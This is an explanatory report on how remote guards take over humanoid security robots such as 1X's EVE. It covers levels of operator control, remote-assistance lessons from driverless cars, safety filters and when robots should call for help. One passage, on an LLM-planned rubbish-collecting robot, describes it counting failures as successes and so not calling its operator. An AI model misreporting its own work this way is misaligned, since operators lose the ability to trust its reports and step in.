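# How human security staff take over humanoid robots during incidents

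## What the human backup is and where it has been used

Humanoid security robots have a roughly human upper body and patrol buildings without anyone steering them. Their software can handle a quiet corridor at night but handles unexpected events poorly, so the companies that sell the robots keep a human backup. When a robot detects something out of order, it alerts a security guard at another location, who sees through its cameras and can move its arms and body. After the guard deals with the problem, the robot resumes its patrol.

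The defining example of this arrangement is EVE, a robot from the Norwegian company 1X, which was called Halodi Robotics until 2023. ADT Commercial, a large American security company now called Everon, invested in Halodi and tested EVE at its own and customers' sites. According to Halodi Robotics (2022), EVE patrols alone until it finds an anomaly. A guard then puts on a virtual reality headset and can use the robot to open doors, control who comes in and pick up objects.

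Most of the work is minor. In *This robot will clean your home and do your laundry*, a 2024 Science Norway interview, 1X's founder Bernt Øivind Børnich gave the example of a door alarm. The guard takes over EVE, sees that someone has put a shoe in the door, has the robot bend down and remove it, and closes the door. His other examples were open windows and a coffee machine left on.

### Who does what during an incident

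The shoe incident includes most of the important steps. It begins with a *call*, a request for an operator, which the robot, an alarm system or a person on site can make. The *operator*, here usually a trained guard, advises, commands or directly controls the robot from a distance. *Teleoperation* means controlling a robot from a distance while seeing through its sensors.

An operator can have one of three levels of control over the robot. With *remote advice*, the operator answers a question or suggests an action, and the robot's software determines whether to follow it. With *remote command*, the operator sets a goal, such as "go to that door", and the robot works out the movements. With *direct control*, the robot's body follows the operator's movements or joystick from moment to moment. The guard who bends EVE down to the shoe is using direct control.

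A *takeover* passes control from the robot's software to the operator, and a *handback* returns it. In newer robots, this software is often a *policy*, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. A takeover begins with an *adaptation stage*, in which the operator is still adjusting to the robot's posture and makes little progress. *Delay* is the time a picture or command takes to travel between robot and operator, measured either one way or as a round trip. If neither the software nor an operator can control the robot reliably, it needs a *safe state* to go into.

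The operator typically works from a *security operations centre*, the room where guards watch cameras and alarms and direct the response. 1X wrote in an account of the partnership that the patrolling robots send their observations to Everon's centre. Knightscope, a Californian company, makes wheeled patrol robots with no arms. It says its remote analysts verify and document each event that the automated system passes to them, talk to people on site through the equipment, coordinate the dispatch of responders and notify the client.

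All of that can happen without a robot, but a mobile robot also lets a guard inspect the site of an alarm remotely. In Security Sales & Integration's *ADT Advances Into Autonomous Security Solutions* (2023), ADT Commercial executive Ed Bacco put the industry's false alarm rate above 90%. Responders can go out to every alarm, which is expensive, or start ignoring them, which he called very common. A guard can check whether an alarm is real more cheaply through a robot already in the building.

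### Why the robot has arms

Segal's investor research piece *1X* (2025) defines a humanoid by its human form and function, typically two-legged walking, jointed arms and hands, and the ability to work in places built for people. EVE fits this definition only from the waist up, because it rolls on a two-wheeled base. It has 25 degrees of freedom (independent ways in which its joints can move) and runs for up to four hours on a charge. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores* gives its height as 6 feet 1 inch (about 185 centimetres) and its weight as 196 pounds (about 89 kilograms).

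EVE moves on wheels, so it can ride a lift, but a guard operating it can't check a stairwell beyond the landing. Bacco said in 2023 that ADT was working towards a two-legged version for stairs, and later one with weather protection for outdoor patrols. Results from EVE apply only partly to walking robots, which have to keep their balance while the operator controls their hands.

The argument for giving the robots arms is that doors, lift buttons and shelves are designed for human bodies. Halodi's chief technology officer, Nicholas Nadeau, gave those examples when he explained the design to Bateman (2022), in *Slowly Bot Surely*. Amazon's Astro for Business, a small wheeled robot, had remote guards but no arms. Human agents could log into it and drive it to the place where an alert had gone off (SiliconANGLE, 2024). A guard could have used it to see the shoe in the door, but not to remove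 it. Amazon ended the programme in September 2024 to concentrate on household robots, so the closure is little evidence of whether arms would have helped.

Arms of human proportions also suit the operator. ADT's guards used virtual reality goggles and a pair of hand controllers, so when a guard reached for something, the robot could reach too. This is probably easier to learn than working each joint from a joystick. Bacco supported the claim with a demonstration at ADT's building in Dallas, but gave no figures for how quickly or reliably guards could do a job this way.

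### EVE at ADT and Everon

ADT Commercial became Halodi's strategic partner in April 2021. It co-led a $10.1 million funding round, according to Silicon Valley Robotics' *Halodi Robotics secures $10.1m in funding for humanoid robots*. Dan Bresingham, the ADT executive in charge, said in Security Systems News' *ADT Commercial introduces humanoid robotics to security industry* that in exchange, ADT would be the only company able to offer the robots once they worked. The robots appealed to ADT because of guard turnover. Bacco complained that guards spend nine to twelve months learning a building and then leave, so the training starts again with their replacements.

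The first customer pilots came in 2022. Bateman reported that three of ADT's customers would test a Halodi prototype under the name Gemini, with two robots at each site. At that point, the prototype could not enter smoke or fire or rescue people, but these were eventual goals.

In March 2022 Halodi announced an order of 140 robots for ADT Commercial, which made the project famous. In the original announcement, Halodi said that several customer pilots were already in progress and that ADT would begin offering the robot to large customers in late 2022. The corrected release omits that sentence without explanation. According to Segal, each robot costs about one million Norwegian kroner ($100,000) to build, and ADT's lease is about half that per robot per year.

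The late-2022 date passed, and in January 2023 ADT (2023) presented the robot as part of a new brand, EvoGuard, described it as still in its piloting phase and aimed to sell it by the end of that year. ADT listed patrolling alone, opening doors, operating lifts and removing obstructions as functions in development. By May, according to Bacco, the robots were patrolling ADT's Dallas building on their own but were not yet opening doors by themselves, which he expected them to do within months. The best figure for the size of the trial comes from a 2023 news summary by OODA Loop, which reported ten humanoids, some at ADT's monitoring centre and some at customers' locations.

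Both companies then changed course. ADT sold its commercial business, which became Everon, for $1.6 billion in August 2023, according to IPVM's *ADT Overview*. 1X decided in August 2024 to focus solely on homes, according to *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025). That month it presented its plans for NEO, a lighter robot with legs.

No public record shows how many of the 140 robots reached ADT or Everon, but Science Norway's reporting gives an upper limit for 2024. It reported that 1X had built 75 EVEs in total and that customers outside the company were using half of them, which is 37 or 38 robots. Some of those customers were in logistics and aerospace, but even if all the robots had gone to Everon, it would have had little more than a quarter of the order. Segal writes that EVE was still in production in June 2025, so later deliveries are possible.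 OODA Loop's company profile, *1X Technologies*, credits Everon with 150 to 250 EVEs, but it gives no source, and its lower figure is twice the total that Science Norway reported.

It is just as hard to establish whether any EVEs still guard a building. 1X wrote on its undated product page, *Meet EVE*, that fleets of EVEs were working on corporate campuses guarded by Everon, where they opened doors, took lifts and used keypads. Segal wrote that EVE was in active commercial use, including for security, as of June 2025, but did not name a site.

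Everon has made much more cautious claims about its own robots. In Everon's *How technology can alleviate surveillance blind spots*, the operations director of its innovation laboratory said the humanoid version was in development and would "eventually" be able to conduct patrols. Another Everon director, William Plante, wrote in ASIS International's *Revolutionizing Security* that security robots in general were limited to basic tasks such as patrolling set routes and reporting anomalies. A development copy of Everon's *Innovation* web page from August 2026 shows no humanoid for sale and still has a footnote describing EvoGuard products as "currently in development".

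Both accounts could be true if the "fleets" were the pilot robots. Everon's deserves more weight because Everon was the customer and, as an investor in 1X with exclusive rights to the product, had every reason to advertise a robot that was ready. It is safest to describe EVE's work as a guard as a real pilot in which ADT showed takeovers to visitors, but which never visibly became a routine service.

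### Three reasons to take over

A person who uses a headset to control a robot from another city may be doing one of three different jobs, and which job it is affects who should do it and how fast.

One reason for a human to take over is to handle a security incident, such as an intruder or a shoe left in a door. The problem is in the building, and the robot may be working perfectly. The operator needs a guard's training and the authority to act, and a delay of even a few minutes can matter.

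Operators also take over to free a robot that is stuck. Nothing is wrong in the building, but the robot can't handle something like an unfamiliar door handle or a corridor full of boxes. 1X's account of the partnership mentions resolving obstacles, along with communication, as a use of teleoperation. This is unlikely to have been rare with EVE in 2023, since a robot that cannot open doors by itself needs either an open route or a person. A technician could do this work as well as a guard could, and it can usually wait.

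The last use is collecting training data, when nothing has gone wrong. The operator performs a task through the robot so that the recording can teach the policy to do it later. Segal describes EVE's training as imitation learning from video and teleoperated demonstrations. Børnich planned to have 1X's own staff control NEO in homes during its first year, and he valued early use of the robots partly for the data it would bring. He added that the company was working on the privacy concerns.

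In practice the categories overlap. Bacco said that when EVE's software has not learned what it is looking at, "it's trained to call home". The robot may have seen a burglar or just a balloon, and the operator has to look to find out whether the building has a problem or only the robot does. Any takeover can also be recorded for training. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the number of takeovers alone. It could fall because the robot gets stuck less often, because the building has had fewer incidents, or because the maker has stopped gathering demonstrations.

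### Security robots in 2026

Many other security robot projects have stalled, as EVE's has. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, from August 2026, reports that the nonprofit newsroom Proof News found evidence of at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015. By contacting contract holders and searching news coverage, Proof News established that at least 13 had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

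Some of the trials were clearly disappointing. Dublin, Ohio, stopped a two-year pilot of a Knightscope robot after less than ten months. The robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no arrests. San Antonio's airport turned down a lease after a one-month test. Other cases are harder to interpret. New York let its Times Square pilot expire without explaining why. Salem, Oregon, ran out of money for its three Daxbots, wheeled robots that patrolled a parking garage, and complaints about the garage stayed low after they left.

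The count is also biased. Reporters can trace a city's contract far more easily than a robot in a private warehouse, so it probably misses quiet successes. Still, its direction agrees with what people in the trade were seeing. IPVM, which published *The Failure of Security Robotics 1.0 Analyzed*, also noted that robots declined between 2023 and 2024 at ISC West, a major security trade show, and that the general boom in robotics had not reached physical security. The guard robots in 404 Media's examples roll or walk on four legs, so the count is evidence about demand for robot guards and only indirectly about humanoids.

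On 3 March 2026, the market leader, Knightscope, announced that it had acquired Event Risk, a national provider of armed and unarmed guards (Knightscope, 2026). Knightscope said that many large clients require a licensed guard company that can respond on site, and that they often rule out companies selling only technology before evaluating their products. The acquisition also lets Knightscope handle the physical tasks that EVE's arms were meant to perform. Remote analysts can see and speak through a wheeled robot, but they can't use it to shut a door. ADT planned to have a guard do such tasks by controlling a robot, whereas Knightscope can now send a guard in person.

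The largest recent contract also combines machines with staff. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the security company Securitas and the robot operator Asylon will supply an American infrastructure organisation with 26 drones and four-legged robots over five years, together with on-site and remote human teams. That works out at roughly $131,000 per system per year, compared with about $50,000 for EVE's lease at Segal's exchange rate. The two prices cover different things, and the gap gives some idea of how much of the price of a robot guarding service may pay for things other than the robot.

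The same caution applies to EVE's apparent saving over human guards. 404 Media puts a private guard's average pay at about $40,000 a year, and staffing one post around the clock takes more than four full-time guards. A robot costs $50,000, but it has to recharge after at most four hours and needs an operator on call, whom Bacco expected to earn more than a typical guard. The saving depends heavily on *robots per operator*, the number of robots that one operator on duty covers.

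Humanoid robots in general are selling well in 2026. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research figure of more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, with theme parks, shops and public venues driving most of the growth. 1X has two projects for its NEO robot, neither of which is a guarding service. It has begun placing NEO with consumers, according to Contrary Research's *1X*, and has a deal to supply up to 10,000 NEOs for industrial use, according to BitcoinWorld's *Humanoid Robots Pivot* (2025).

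The most prominent current proposal for humanoid guards is still a sales pitch. The American company Foundation wants its Phantom robot to patrol the border with Mexico and alert federal agents when it detects people. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, says he has demonstrated the technology to Department of Homeland Security officials and is starting to negotiate contracts with national security bodies. *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), a reposted Fox News report, includes the department's statement that it had no pilot programs or active prime contracts with Foundation.

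Foundation has sent two Phantom robots to the front in Ukraine, ostensibly for reconnaissance. In *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, Wilkins (2026) doubts that the company lets such expensive machines move around there without a lot of human help.

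## Choosing how much control the operator gets

Before a security robot goes into service, its designers have to decide how much control to give the guard who answers its calls. Sales material can be vague about this. Humanoid's *Fallback Strategy*, an undated page from a company that deploys humanoid robots, describes a remote operator stepping in to "guide or override" the robot's behaviour, which could mean remote advice, remote command or direct control.

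### One event at each level

Suppose a humanoid on night patrol detects a shape on the floor of an office corridor. A cleaner has collapsed there, but the robot's software can't distinguish a person from a heap of coats. The robot stops a few metres away and calls the operator.

With remote advice, the guard gets a picture and a question, such as "Is this a person?", and sends back one word. The software still decides whether to accept the answer, whether to go closer and what to say through the loudspeaker. If the answer comes late, the robot waits and the cleaner goes without help. If the guard answers "no" by mistake, the robot walks around the cleaner and continues its patrol. The software is unlikely to catch that mistake, because it sent the question only when its own evidence was inconclusive.

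With remote command, the guard sees live video and perhaps a map, picks a spot beside the cleaner and tells the robot to go there and point its camera down. The robot works out the steps, keeps its balance and avoids the furniture. A command that arrives a second late is usually harmless because the robot plans its path from current sensor data. If the command is wrong, the robot still walks properly but goes to the wrong place, and the guard will probably notice and correct the error.

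With direct control, the guard puts on a headset and moves the robot's arms with their own. They can bend down for a closer look at the cleaner's face or pull a fallen chair out of the way. The guard makes almost all the decisions about the task, while the software at most keeps the robot upright and blocks some dangerous movements. Late messages matter much more here because a wrong movement can hit the cleaner before anyone corrects it. If the cleaner rolls over, for example, the robot's hand keeps moving towards where the shoulder was.

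The most useful thing the guard can do is call an ambulance, which requires no control over the robot. After a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. The child reported minor injuries.

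### What speaks for each level

Remote advice requires the least from the operator and the network. A guard needs little training to answer a question about a picture, and a single image may be enough. Remote advice also seems less tiring. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) reports that operators who corrected what a car's software had perceived, a task close to remote advice, had a lower mental load than operators who drove the car directly.

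Remote command relies more on the robot. In waypoint guidance, a driving equivalent, the operator marks points along a route and the car drives it. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains that this method tolerates network delay better because the car makes the final decision, but for the same reason more of the car's software has to work. An operator therefore can't command a robot through a situation if the software needed to carry out the command has failed.

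Direct control works in the widest range of situations the software doesn't understand, and it can start immediately. In the road test in *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), operators got a real car with passengers past a construction site both by driving it directly and by drawing a path for it. Operators who drove directly set off at once, while those who drew a path had to plan first, although the drive could then be faster. However, direct control is sensitive to a bad connection. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) describes another test drive in which setting a path saved no time at first but was safer when the connection failed or the delay was high.

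These results apply to humanoids better for moving around than for handling objects. A car has a steering wheel and two pedals, and its software can already follow a path. EVE had many more joints to control and couldn't open doors by itself during its pilot program, so the command "open that door" would have been useless, and a person had to move the arms. But EVE could patrol alone, so a guard would have gained little by steering it down a clear corridor.

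Direct control also leaves the clearest record of who acted. If the robot's hand copies the guard's, the guard performed the action, unless the software altered the movement. With remote command, the guard sets the goal and the software chooses the movements. Responsibility is hardest to trace with remote advice, because the software acts on a fact or an opinion from the guard. Driverless-car companies and their critics have been arguing about this problem.

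### How driverless-car companies chose

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American driverless-vehicle companies whether their remote staff could drive the vehicles. Six replied that staff only advise. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's specialists cannot drive its trucks, and that a truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers its request. According to Motional's letter to Markey, its car stops and sends an agent a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. The car proceeds only if its sensors show that the way is safe.

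Waymo takes the same position. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says that its agents respond to requests from the car and give advice that the software "can decide to use or reject". Its letter to Markey adds that the software resolves most of its own questions before an agent answers. One tool gives agents more control. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

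Tesla gives its operators all three levels. They can advise the car, send it set commands such as a short nudge forwards or a new waypoint, and drive it as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then enforces a limit of 10 mph (16 km/h). The system also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla's reason is that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. A building has the same problem when a robot gets stuck in front of a fire exit.

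Tesla's approach has already led to some minor crashes. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) identifies three in Tesla's reports to the road safety regulator. Remote operators drove into a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph and a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Crash reports leave out the interventions that went well, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often interventions fail. Outsiders can't calculate that rate because Tesla doesn't publish the total number of remote interventions.

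All three speeds are below Tesla's limit. A speed limit makes this kind of crash milder, but it can't stop an operator from steering into a fence. Any collision avoidance active in these cars didn't prevent the crashes either.

### When advice amounts to driving

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, rejects the sharp distinction between advising and driving. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he imagines a shuttle on a fixed track whose driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. He moves the driver to a remote centre and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Then he adds software that handles most lights alone and asks the person about the colour only when the software is uncertain. Finally, the company changes the person's job title to "assistant".

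Someone who wrongly presses "go" at a red light can cause the same crash at every stage, and Koopman finds no stage at which that person obviously stops being a driver. He concludes that people owe other road users a duty of care if their advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that matters for safety.

*All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes a January 2024 incident in which a remote operator mistakenly told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car drove through it. A moped rider, presumably reacting to the car, fell and slid, though no injuries were reported.

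Waymo answers that its software performs the whole driving task and treats what the agent sends as information, or, as it told a Senate hearing, "just one additional input". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replied that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. Waymo also cites an outside audit that confirmed its practices follow the industry's guidance on remote assistance. Koopman is unimpressed by that guidance, which comes from a consortium of driverless-vehicle companies.

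Waymo's argument is stronger when a person suggests a route than when they supply a fact. Its letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. The software could check that suggestion against its own observations, but it has no comparable check when it asks a person the colour of a light it can't make out. Koopman points out in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that a person has a part in the result if their answer can change what the machine does, and that there is no reason to ask them if it can't.

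Koopman proposes six roles in place of "driver" and "assistant", and three of them describe a guard's work well. In the corridor, the guard is a decider when confirming that the shape is a person, a responder when organising help, and an operator when moving the robot's arms. A guard could take on all three roles within minutes, and the robot's log should record when each began.

### The school bus in Austin

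A case from Texas is a good test of whether software filters out bad advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

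The agent replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including several with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, points out that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The details suggest where such filters are weakest. The car had stopped by itself as a precaution, and the agent's answer removed the grounds for it. Passing the bus didn't require hitting anything, so a collision check would have had nothing to block. Whether it was safe to go depended on the fact the software had requested from the agent.

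Markey's staff also ask whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. This seems unlikely if the bus had its signals on the whole time the car was waiting, as the NTSB account suggests, but investigators have not yet determined a cause.

We can't tell from one failure how often the filter works. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff intervene, and there is no public count of the bad answers the software rejected. Removing the human wouldn't have solved Waymo's problem with school buses either. Waymo had already recalled more than 3,000 cars over a software defect that could make them pass stopped buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, and that in November 2026 the regulator began investigating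 whether the fix was adequate.

Like the car in Austin, a security robot that asks "Is this a person?" can get a wrong answer. Its designers should assume this will sometimes happen and consider which error is worse. Checking a heap of coats takes only a minute, but if the robot walks away from a collapsed cleaner, the cleaner could die. A single "no" therefore shouldn't be enough to send the robot away. It could first go closer, speak to the person or show the picture to another guard.

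### Limits that should stay on under direct control

Under direct control, the software has no plan of its own to compare with the operator's. It can still block or alter movements that would break a fixed limit on balance, collisions, speed or force.

The robot should always control its own balance. A guard in a headset can't feel the robot's weight shift, and a robot that falls beside an injured person could injure them further. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, built a controller that first turns the requested motion into joint movements, then alters them as little as possible to avoid collisions and respect the joints' limits, and finally calculates motor forces that keep the feet from lifting or slipping. They tested it on a real humanoid during walking, teleoperation and balancing on one leg.

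The middle stage is a *safety filter*. It relies on a number, h, that is positive or zero while the robot is safe. For a hand near a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus a margin of 5 centimetres. The filter passes any command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α(h) is an allowance that shrinks to zero as h does. Suppose the designer sets α(h) to 2h per second. A hand 10 centimetres outside the margin may then approach at up to 20 centimetres per second, a hand 1 centimetre outside it at up to 2, and a hand at the margin may not approach at all. If the operator asks for more, the filter sends the closest command that obeys the rule.

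Real robots don't follow commands perfectly, and people may bump into them. Lee and colleagues allow for this with a weaker guarantee, which lets the robot pass the limit by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. The margin around a person should therefore be wider than the smallest acceptable gap.

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar filter on a task that resembles a guard's. An operator in a headset controlled the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches. The operator chose the target, and the filter kept the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from everything else in its model of the scene. If the operator kept pushing when the tool was at that boundary, the arm returned to its starting position and waited for recalibration and a new authorisation.

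The operator reported success in 10 of 12 rounds, including all 10 in which the target stayed the same, and the robot never operated the wrong switch. The tests on the real robot included no runs without the filter for comparison. In a separate simulation, operators completed all nine attempts safely with the filter and five of nine without it. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a filter can prevent errors without hindering the operator.

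A corridor with people in it would be harder. The robot built its model of the scene once, from about 30 seconds of camera footage taken before the operator took control, so it could not have accounted for a person who moved afterwards. The arm's automatic return also bypasses the filter, which is reasonable in front of a wall of switches but risky with someone standing beside the robot. A security robot would need to track people continuously and check its automatic movements as well as the operator's commands.

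Speed and force limits matter most once contact is allowed. A robot that must stay 5 centimetres away from everything can't pick up a shoe, so it has to be allowed to touch some objects, and distance no longer protects those. Liu and colleagues capped the arm joints at 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second, but their filter controls distance, not force. Near people, a security robot should have a lower speed limit and a separate limit on how hard it can push.

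### When an operator may need to override a limit

The most common reason will be that the job requires contact. The switch experiment offers a good model, in which the operator names one object and the filter exempts only that object. A guard could select the shoe in the door, and the filter would still protect the door frame and any people nearby.

Limits can also conflict with each other. In *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025), an operator had a G1 put both arms into a cabinet with a tight opening, and the controller had to relax some of its limits in simulation and on the real robot. The experiment also used the operator's headset to locate obstacles, which would not work for a guard in another building. That guard would have to depend on the robot's sensors, which might wrongly register smoke or a reflection in a glass door as an obstacle and stop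 the robot in the middle of an escape route.

An override should therefore be available, but it should apply to one limit and one object, expire after a short time and leave a record. The operator shouldn't be able to switch off the robot's balance control. If the robot needs to kneel or sit, the operator can send a remote command and let the software control the descent.

The table below applies this reasoning to typical events. The choices are judgements, since most of the evidence comes from cars and laboratory robots.

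| Event | Level to start with | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear shape or noise | Remote advice | Remote command for a closer look before the guard dismisses it |
| Door alarm | Remote command to go to the door | Direct control to remove an object, with contact allowed for that object only |
| Person lying on the floor | Remote command to approach and open an audio link, while the guard calls an ambulance | Direct control to clear obstacles, at low speed and force |
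| Suspected intruder | Remote command to keep the person in view from a distance | Direct control of the cameras if needed; a person on site should handle any physical contact |
| Visitor at a locked door | Remote advice, with the guard confirming who it is | Direct control if the robot can't work the door |
| Smoke in a corridor | Remote command to look from a distance or withdraw | Override of a false obstacle if it blocks the robot's retreat |
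| Robot stuck among boxes | Remote advice on a route | Direct control at low speed, with collision avoidance on |

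## Detecting an incident and calling the operator

The guard can't use any of these controls until a call comes in. Even a robot that never gets tired can misclassify an incident it films as harmless, so a building needs several sources of calls, preferably ones that don't all fail for the same reason. *Benefits of Humanoid Robotics in Guarding*, a 2022 ASIS International article sponsored by ADT Commercial, makes detecting an incident and calling the operator sound easy. It describes humanoid guards as "constantly alert" and able to connect with a standby operator when an incident occurs.

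### Where calls come from

The most obvious source of alerts is the robot's own software, which searches camera, microphone and heat-sensor data for things such as people, smoke and open doors. This covers corridors without fixed sensors, but only while the robot is there. If it passes a door once an hour, someone can come and go between visits. The software also misses kinds of events that its designers didn't prepare it for.

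A robot can also call the operator when it is unsure how to do its task. For example, it may not find a way past some boxes, or its software may be unable to classify what the camera shows, which was when EVE would "call home". The robot won't make this kind of call if its software records a failure as a success.

Building alarms work wherever the robot is, and they don't depend on its judgement. However, each sensor registers only one physical fact. A door contact shows that the door opened but not who opened it, so it can't detect an intruder who follows an employee inside.

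People on site can explain what is happening better than any sensor. The wheeled Knightscope robot in New York's Times Square subway station had a panic button that riders could press to alert patrol officers, according to KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound ‘autonomous security robot’* (2024). At night nobody may be around to press it, and an injured person may not be able to reach it.

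The last source is an operator already watching the robot's video. Even this operator can miss an incident, because people are bad at spotting rare events. *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Wooy and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 58 people each went through 1,000 trials, with up to seven seconds per trial to decide whether a target was present. In one group, the only target appeared in the last trial, and 1 person out of 14 found it.

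This general laboratory task was hard. People detected only about half of the targets even when half the trials contained one. In the group with a target in every tenth trial, nobody found the final target, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Guards watching real video might do much better, but it would be unwise to rely on them to notice a single brief incident during a quiet night.

### The robot that is wrong and confident

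In the example of the collapsed cleaner, the robot asks the guard if its software puts the chance that the shape is a person at 50%. If the software is almost certain that the shape is a heap of coats, the robot walks on without calling. No door has opened, so there is no building alarm either, and nobody else is on site to help.

Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) saw a less serious version of this in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*. In a mock home, a wheeled robot with an arm collected rubbish and loaded it onto a second, smaller robot for transport. A large language model planned the work one action at a time and received a success or failure result after each. After a failure, it could try again or request help from a remote operator, who then controlled the arm through a headset and gave the planner a one-sentence description of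 what they had done.

Twelve participants each did three 25-minute runs, with six pieces of rubbish to collect in each. The robots delivered 2.7 pieces on average when participants controlled them throughout, 1.6 when participants helped only on request, and none without help. The difference between full control and help on request wasn't statistically significant, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. Most of the gap came from the difficult items, empty bottles and waste paper, of which the robots delivered an average of 1.5 under full control and 0.66 with help on request.

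Robots clearly did better when they could request help, but they scored zero without it, so any help would look good by comparison. The order of the runs may also have favoured help on request, because everyone did the full-control run first and had more practice by the second. Some participants lost time by answering a request with written instructions when the robot needed them to take over its arm.

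How the robot failed on its own matters more for security work. It sometimes dropped an object without detecting it, then got stuck repeating its object detection. Some of the checks it used to judge success or failure were also weak. For example, a trip to another room counted as a success if the software could generate a path there. Hasegawa and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine wrong judgments in detail, including cases where the robot doesn't ask for help because it hasn't detected a failure.

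Their planner was OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, and newer models would probably catch more of these errors. The weakness remains, however, if the software that makes a mistake also decides whether to report it. Designers can add checks that don't rely on that software's judgement. A timer can call the operator when the robot has made no progress for a minute, whatever its software reports. After the robot closes a door, it can compare its own assessment with the signal from the door contact. A heat sensor can help distinguish a person from coats.

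### When a call is worth its cost

Calls take up a guard's time, so the robot needs a rule for when to make one. Let p be the probability that an incident is real, given everything the robot has observed. Let L be the loss that a call would avert if the incident is real, and C the cost of the call. The robot incurs C every time it calls but averts L only when the incident is real, so the average net benefit of a call is pL − C. The robot should call when this is positive:

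p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

The robot should use different probability thresholds for different events when deciding whether to call. Suppose a call costs $10 of a guard's time. If calling about a real break-in would prevent a $2,000 loss, the robot should call whenever the probability of a break-in is above 0.5%. If calling about a blocked route would save only $50 of patrol time, the robot should call only when the probability of a blockage is above 20%.

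L is only the harm that the call can still prevent. If a burglar left hours ago, L is small even if the owner lost a lot, because an immediate call would prevent little of that loss. When someone's heart has stopped, L is very large at first and falls with every minute.

The rule depends on the robot's estimate of p. When the robot is confident but wrong, this estimate is far too low, so under the rule the robot does not call the operator.

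### An illustrative night shift

These invented numbers illustrate a problem that any detector of rare events will have. Suppose a robot judges 100 scenes per shift, and 1 scene in 1,000 is a real incident. On average, that makes one incident every ten shifts. The designers can choose between two settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents detected | 95% | 80% |
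| Harmless scenes that cause a false alarm | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real calls per shift | 0.095 | 0.08 |
| False calls per shift | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| All calls per shift | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| Share of calls that are real | 9% | 44% |
| Real incidents missed | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |

The looser setting correctly classifies about 99% of harmless scenes, but 91% of its calls are false. There are 999 harmless scenes for every real incident, so a 1% error rate produces about ten false calls for each real one. ADT's Ed Bacco gave a similar figure for the security industry, a false alarm rate of over 90%.

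The stricter setting misses four times as many incidents as the looser one, although it looks much better to the guard who answers the calls. Over a year of nightly shifts, the looser setting produces about 400 calls and the stricter one about 66. The looser setting also detects five or six more incidents, or one for every 61 extra calls. It is therefore worth using if detecting an incident prevents a loss of more than 61 times the cost of a call.

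At $10 per call, 61 calls cost $610. Finding a collapsed person is worth more than that, and finding an open window probably isn't, so it makes sense to use the looser setting for people on the floor and the stricter one for windows. With the stricter setting alone, the guard would get a call only every five or six nights and could get out of practice.

Staging incidents would reveal the robot's blind spots much sooner than having a guard review scenes that the robot dismissed. With the looser setting, only about 1 dismissed scene in 20,000 contains an incident, so a guard who reviewed ten random scenes a night would find one roughly every five years.

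### What false alarms do to the guard

So far, the example assumes that the guard answers every call. Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low to miss as few critical events as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the resulting false alarms can reduce operators' trust, so that they respond more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

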